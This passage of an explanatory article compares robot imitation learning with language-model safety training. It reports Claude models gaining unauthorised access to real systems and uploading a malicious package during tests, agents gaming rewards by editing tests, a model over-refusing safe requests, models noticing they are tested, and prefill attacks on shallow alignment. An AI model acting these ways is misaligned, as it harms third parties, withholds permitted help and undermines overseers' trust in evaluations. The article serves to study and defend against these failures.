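Text has no counterpart to this controller. A wrong token stays in the context, and a wrong command may leave a file damaged until someone repairs it. The nearest equivalent to a chunk is a script of ten commands that an agent runs without reading any output in between. If the second command fails, the other eight may make things worse, and the agent misses the error message that could have helped it recover. Ignoring the state between individual tokens would also be harmful. A model that chose its second word without considering the first could write "good you", as in Huszár's analysis of scheduled sampling. Chunking may still save time, but the stability argument for it doesn't apply to text.

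### What robot teams do now

The two fields used to differ sharply in prior training. ALVINN learned to steer from a few minutes of driving, while a language model has already trained on text from much of the web before fine-tuning starts. More flexible learners also seem to need less correction. In Laskey and colleagues' 2016 tests in simulated grid worlds, DAgger clearly helped a linear learner, but its advantage disappeared with large decision trees that could represent the expert's policy.

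The newest robot models, known as vision-language-action models, have broad prior training as well. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built one on a language-and-vision model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company then improves it with a method called RECAP:

1. The model trains on demonstrations of a particular task, such as making espresso.
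2. The robot attempts the task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. The software uses these estimates to mark each of the robot's actions as better or worse than a chosen standard. It always marks human corrections as good.
5. The model trains on all the actions, with these marks as an extra input. In use, it always receives the mark for a good action.

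On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These gains come from all of RECAP's components together, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

Amin and colleagues use human-gated corrections but don't think corrections alone are enough. They describe a takeover as "a disruptive event" and say that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve details such as speed. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes, and rewards help with the rest. In DAgger's theory, by contrast, the expert's action is the standard to match.

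In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that human corrections can be consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others. Their method keeps the robot's movements close to the human's in the consistent directions and gives reinforcement learning more freedom in the others. With the same amount of new data, it succeeded 91.2% of the time across four tasks, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method that didn't make this distinction.

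Another danger of keeping recordings of failures is that the robot may copy the failures. If a robot drops a towel and a person then helps it pick the towel up, copying the whole recording also teaches the robot to drop the towel. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using such recordings on a real robot that folded towels. In the disturbed trials, a person moved an object, interfered with the robot or made its grip slip.

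| Training data | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| With whole recordings of failure and recovery | 0% | Not tested |
| With the steps before the recovery removed | 40% | 20% |
| Four times as much recovery data, actions not marked as good or bad | 20% | 20% |
| The same data, actions marked as good or bad | 70% | 70% |

Liufu and colleagues attribute the collapse in the second row to causal confusion, in which the robot treats its own mistake as the cue for a correction. But their policy receives only the current observation, so it can't detect that it made a mistake earlier. A simpler explanation is that the policy learned to make the mistake by imitating its training data.

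The main tests used only ten trials per task and condition, so 40% means four successes. Removing the bad steps prevented the harm in this test but did no better than training on demonstrations alone. The full method, which marks actions much as RECAP does, raised success in disturbed trials from 20% to 75% across towel folding and pouring water, but it needed a lot of recovery data to work well. With half as much recovery data, it did about as well as a version of RECAP that used the same recordings.

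Experiments with these robots also suggest that broad prior training doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from failures. In simulation, a large pre-trained model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations succeeded in 27% of ordinary trials but only 15% of trials where its grip was made to fail.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained a learner on its own turns and found that language agents need the same protection against copying mistakes. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* leaves tool outputs out of the loss as well.

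On-policy distillation can train on a learner's bad tokens because the expert scores them and the learner doesn't copy them. The expert's scores may become unreliable after an agent makes an early error, so *SAGE-OPD* (2026) chooses which turns to train on and how much to trust the expert at each one.

### When an agent's mistakes reach the real world

DAgger lets the learner make mistakes so that the expert can correct them. This is safe for a model writing practice answers, since a developer can delete a bad answer before anyone uses it. It is also fairly safe for an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer system. But that safety depends on the isolation, and several tests in 2026 showed that the isolation can fail.

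In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Resetting the test environment would not remove the package from the repository or from any computer that had already downloaded it.

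This can also happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

These incidents, which happened during testing, show that an agent's actions can be as hard to undo as a robot's. In DAgger's theorem, an intrusion into someone else's system can have a very large u, because the expert can't undo it by taking over afterwards. The incidents are not evidence that imitation caused the behaviour.

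Robotics teams deal with this by limiting what the learner can do while it practises. Kelly and colleagues had a safety driver in the car throughout their tests, but they note that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. An agent can send a command before anyone has read it, and a later review may miss the command. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A takeover is likely to come too late for irreversible actions, so the agent needs approval before it takes them.

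## Safety failures that appear in both fields

Requiring approval before irreversible actions limits the damage an agent can do, but developers also need to know which mistakes to expect. Four problems in robot learning have close counterparts in language models. A learner may be unable to recover from a bad start, do well on tests that poorly predict its behaviour in use, fail to ask for help, or find a way to score well without doing the task.

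### Failing to recover

ALVINN's raw training images showed the road only from the middle, so they contained no examples of steering back to the middle. Safety training can leave the same kind of gap. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests using example responses that refuse from the first word, so none of the examples shows what to do if a harmful answer has already begun.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) studied this gap in two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. The Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of 330 harmful requests. The paper also compared each model's next-token probabilities throughout harmful answers with those of the version before safety training. The probabilities differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mainly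 changed how responses begin.

Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(it begins) × P(it continues, given that it has begun)

Suppose that safety training lowers a model's chance of starting a harmful answer from 70% to 0.1% but leaves its chance of finishing one it has started at 90%. The model then gives a harmful answer to fewer than one request in a thousand. Qi and colleagues measured how often the Llama model continued a harmful answer after being given its first tokens. It did so 42% of the time with 5 tokens and 57% of the time with 40.

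People who write example responses have no reason to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so their examples don't show a model how to stop partway. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses doesn't teach this either. Once the model nearly always refuses immediately, almost none of its responses begin harmfully, so training rarely penalises it for continuing a harmful answer. DAgger has the same limitation because it collects corrections only in states that the learner reaches.

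The team's remedy therefore resembles Pomerleau's shifted camera images more than DAgger. They constructed the missing states artificially:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r.
2. Choose a number k. Half of the time it is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
3. Place the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the request.
4. Train the model to write the refusal from there, with the loss −log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k).

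The harmful tokens are in the context but not in the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The team fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 of these recovery examples, along with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them. Harmful continuations fell from 42% to 2.8% after 5 harmful tokens and from 57% to 4.5% after 40. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the safety training.

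Examples of recovery fixed the failure in both fields without a change to the learner's design, which is good evidence of a shared mechanism. But a van drifts off course through its own errors, while a language model's response often begins harmfully because someone is trying to make it do so.

### Training safety on the model's own outputs

In 2026 several teams applied on-policy self-distillation to safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher safety instructions as its extra information, instead of a worked solution. The team started with reasoning models that still answered many harmful requests, so the learners' own attempts included many harmful beginnings to correct.

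They compared this method with fine-tuning each model on safe answers that it had written in advance. Both methods drew on the same pool of requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that led to a harmful response, where lower is better, and the average score on five reasoning and coding tests:

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: fixed answers | Harmful: on-policy | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: fixed answers | Reasoning: on-policy |
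|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

On-policy training did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from using the learner's own text, because the methods also differed in other ways. The on-policy learner received the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, and the team had searched 30 candidate instructions for the one that made the teacher safest.

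The teacher's advice also has the weakness that researchers found in mathematics. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the learner begin an answer to a harmful request and had the teacher finish it. The longer the learner's unsafe text, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. They therefore limited the learner's attempts to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest limit at which the teacher still made at least 75% of answers safe. With Qwen3-1.7B, this adjustable limit produced safe responses to 86.1% of harmful requests, compared with 82.8% for a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens. Training only on the roughly 2% of tokens that mattered for safety raised the figure to 91.2%.

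*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious side effect, a loss of helpfulness. The researchers gave the teacher a set of written safety principles and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text. Judges then compared its answers with the original model's. Its win rate was 65% for safety but 25% for helpfulness, where 50% would mean no difference. Its answers also became shorter, less varied and more formulaic. For example, when asked about training circus elephants, the original model explained the methods and why experts condemn them, while the retrained model began with a refusal.

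The team traced this collapse to the teacher, which wrote short, cautious answers when it had the principles in its prompt. Training with reverse KL then made the learner concentrate on those answers. Similarly, the drone controller copied the pilot's exaggerated turns. In both cases, the expert behaved differently when giving corrections than it would have when doing the task normally.

Wen and colleagues fixed the problem by first fine-tuning the teacher to follow the principles without losing the original model's style. On-policy training with this teacher raised the safety win rate to 78% and the helpfulness win rate to 81%. The collapse is therefore avoidable, but researchers who measured only safety would not have detected it.

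*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also used a teacher with a written safety policy and reverse KL, but reports no such collapse. With Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy training reduced harmful responses from 31.5% to 7.0%, and fine-tuning on safe demonstrations reduced them to 8.0%. On a test of answering harmless requests that look dangerous, the original model scored 94.4%, compared with 88.8% after on-policy training and 81.6% after fine-tuning. This test measures needless refusals, so it could miss answers that are shorter and less useful.

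Safety training also has to survive later fine-tuning, even on tasks unrelated to safety. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, trained a standard model by having a teacher correct the model's own responses. The teacher's developers had built safety into its pre-training. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on the trained model by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with only conventional safety training.

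### Tests that mislead

Researchers usually test an imitation-trained model by comparing its actions with the expert's on recordings left out of training. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked how well this test predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town, saved versions of each during training, and tested them in a second town with different weather. Among the half with the lowest steering errors, the error correlated at only 0.39 with the share of trips completed.

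Two driving networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first had briefly made a large steering error in a turn, which barely changed its average error but was enough to cause a crash.

When the test data included recoveries from deliberate disturbances, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two extra cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, which show roughly what a car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, it reached 0.77. A test therefore predicted driving better when it included states away from the expert's path, as one would expect if covariate shift were part of the problem.

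Adding such data to the *training* set had less consistent effects. Training on disturbed driving raised success in the new town from 4% to 20% with one camera, but lowered it from 8% to 4% with three. Each figure comes from only 25 trips, so the increase amounts to four trips and the decrease to one.

Counting the frames in which the network missed the expert's steering angle by more than 10% also helped. This error measure gave a correlation of 0.64 and identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the usual squared error did so in 6.

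But this measure worked less well on harder routes. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested it on 82 variants of a more modern driving network and found that it had a correlation of 0.56 with a score that combined progress and traffic violations. They raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to frames where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and checked how much its outputs varied. On longer drives with a real remote-controlled car, however, ordinary error predicted the driving score better than their weighted measure did.

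In an early example from language models, the loss was misleading in the other direction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. During fine-tuning, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes improved people's ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI therefore used a reward model's scores to choose between versions. A likely reason for the mismatch is that log loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's exact words, while people can be equally happy with different ones.

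Loss is sometimes the better guide, though. Developers who fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning tend to pick the version with the highest test score after fine-tuning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to check this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples eight times instead of twice gave better scores after fine-tuning but worse ones after reinforcement learning. Held-out loss predicted the final scores better because it rose as the model overfitted and lost some of its potential to improve.

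The two results are compatible because InstructGPT's raters judged the answers a model gave at the time, while Kang and colleagues were predicting how much a model could still learn.

For agents, a written test can be misleading in much the same way as a recording of good driving. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested models on 656 cases involving tasks such as refunds, server maintenance and healthcare administration. In some cases, the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others, it had to investigate with tools and then act, or correctly decide not to. The table shows success rates for each model with its own family's agent software:

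| Model | Judging a proposed action | Investigating, then not acting | Taking one action | Taking several dependent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% |

GLM-5.2 tied for the best score at judging actions but did far worse than the others when it had to act, so a developer who chose a model from the first column alone could make a serious mistake. Scores drop from the first column to the others partly because the tasks are harder and the scoring is stricter. The columns use different cases, and an agent that acts fails if it skips a single required check, even if the outcome is right.

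### Not knowing when to ask

DAgger takes a lot of a human expert's time and doesn't teach the learner when it needs help. With HG-DAgger, a person has to watch continuously and decide when to take over. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to make this decision. For a state s, its target is

safe(s) = 0 if the learner's action differs from the expert's by more than τ, and 1 otherwise

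where τ is the largest acceptable difference. Once trained, the network estimates this value without consulting the expert. The learner drives while the value is 1, and the expert drives when it is 0. This only works if the second network recognises trouble. It also learns from a limited set of states, so in a very unfamiliar one it may be as wrong as the learner.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases a robot's decision to ask a human for help on both novelty and risk, and takes into account a budget for that help. The two reasons differ, since an empty corridor that the robot has never seen is novel but not very risky, while threading a needle is risky even after a hundred attempts.

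*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee for an idealised learner that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and asks for help with the remaining probability. The setting has no resets, even during training, so it includes tasks in which a mistake can't be undone.

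In a simplified version, suppose two explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour are still plausible. Under the first, the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes the lower figure for each action, so it turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. As it gathers evidence, the probabilities under the plausible explanations converge, so it asks less often.

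If one of the explanations is correct, the learner never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When it asks, with probability q, the demonstrator chooses. This makes each action at most 1 + q times as likely as if the demonstrator had been in charge all along. If the values of q add up to at most Q in every run, then for any event E

P_learner(E) ≤ e^Q · P_demonstrator(E)

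With Q = 3, an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has at most about a 20-in-a-million chance under the learner. Cohen and colleagues proved a bound of this kind and showed that the learner's questions quickly become rarer. Asking beforehand is especially valuable in the cliff example, where correcting the learner after its mistake was useless. But the guarantee requires a demonstrator who is always available, and the learner can only be about as safe as that demonstrator. The method also compares a list of plausible explanations, which ordinary neural networks don't keep.

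Current language agents often act before they know enough. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. Before paying, it should confirm that this charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Checking a different charge for the same amount isn't enough. Many of the agents' failures began at this checking stage, when they acted too early or stopped investigating too soon. Once an agent had the necessary evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly.

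The benchmark measures whether agents look things up, not whether they ask a person for help, so it covers only part of the problem that SafeDAgger addresses. It also doesn't show that imitation caused the agents' haste. Demonstrations by experts who already knew the facts could teach haste, but so could rewards for finishing quickly. A shared mechanism is therefore less certain here than for recovery.

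The benchmark's scoring software records which facts an agent has established and about which customer, file or payment. A developer could adapt this method as a safeguard that blocks an action until the agent has established the required facts, but someone would first have to specify which facts each action requires.

### Gaming the replacement for the expert

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's demonstrations with a score, but a learner can raise its score in ways nobody intended. *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 OpenAI post, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

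A robot that copies a competent person is unlikely to discover this trick, because the person would grasp the object. But measures of agreement with an expert can also reward bad behaviour. When the car drives off a cliff, its actions match its expert's while it is in mid-air, and a language model stuck in a loop can match its teacher's prediction of the next repetition.

A comparison by Wen and colleagues may show reward gaming in safety training. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning with a reward for both safety and helpfulness. The model then scored 100% on one safety test, but on another, the share of safe requests it complied with fell from 95% to 52%. Refusing is an easy way to avoid a penalty for harm. A different model trained with the same method kept its rate at 97%, so the effect isn't inevitable.

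Agents have more ways to game a score because they can change the system they work in. For instance, a coding agent rewarded only for passing a project's tests can edit the tests instead of fixing the bug.

As with the robot's camera, one remedy is to give the evaluator more information. Lin and colleagues' evaluator examines the whole sequence of tool calls, so it fails a refund made without the required checks, which an evaluator limited to the final account balance would accept. Developers can also combine rewards with demonstrations or human corrections, as the RECAP method for robots does, so that training doesn't depend entirely on the score.

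### Where the analogy fails

Roboticists mostly worry about accidental causes of failure, such as wind, poor light and the learner's own mistakes. Language models also face people who search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour. DAgger's guarantee bounds the learner's average error over the states it reaches by itself. A model that behaves badly in one state in a thousand has a low average error, but an attacker who finds that state can return the model to it every time.

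Fu and colleagues measured this difference with a set of human-written attacks. After on-policy safety training, the attacks succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts against Qwen3-8B, but at least one attack worked for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested. Against attacks that adapted to the model's responses, on-policy training did worse than fine-tuning on fixed answers for three of the five models. We can't expect training on a model's own outputs to cover states that only an attacker would look for.

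Testing a language model also differs from testing a robot. Robotics researchers dealt with misleading recordings by letting the learner act and watching what happened. This worked for ALVINN because its input was a picture of the road, which looked the same whether or not Pomerleau was running a test. A language model's input may contain signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient file, and the model can behave differently because of them.

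Some language models consider whether they are being tested. During safety tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was. This makes its good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, though it doesn't prove that it would have behaved differently. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude models discounted signs that the systems they were breaking into were real.

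One could call this another form of covariate shift, since the states in testing differ from those in use. But the usual remedy, collecting more rollouts, doesn't help if every rollout contains the same signs of a test. Developers need to build tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work and monitor what it does after release.
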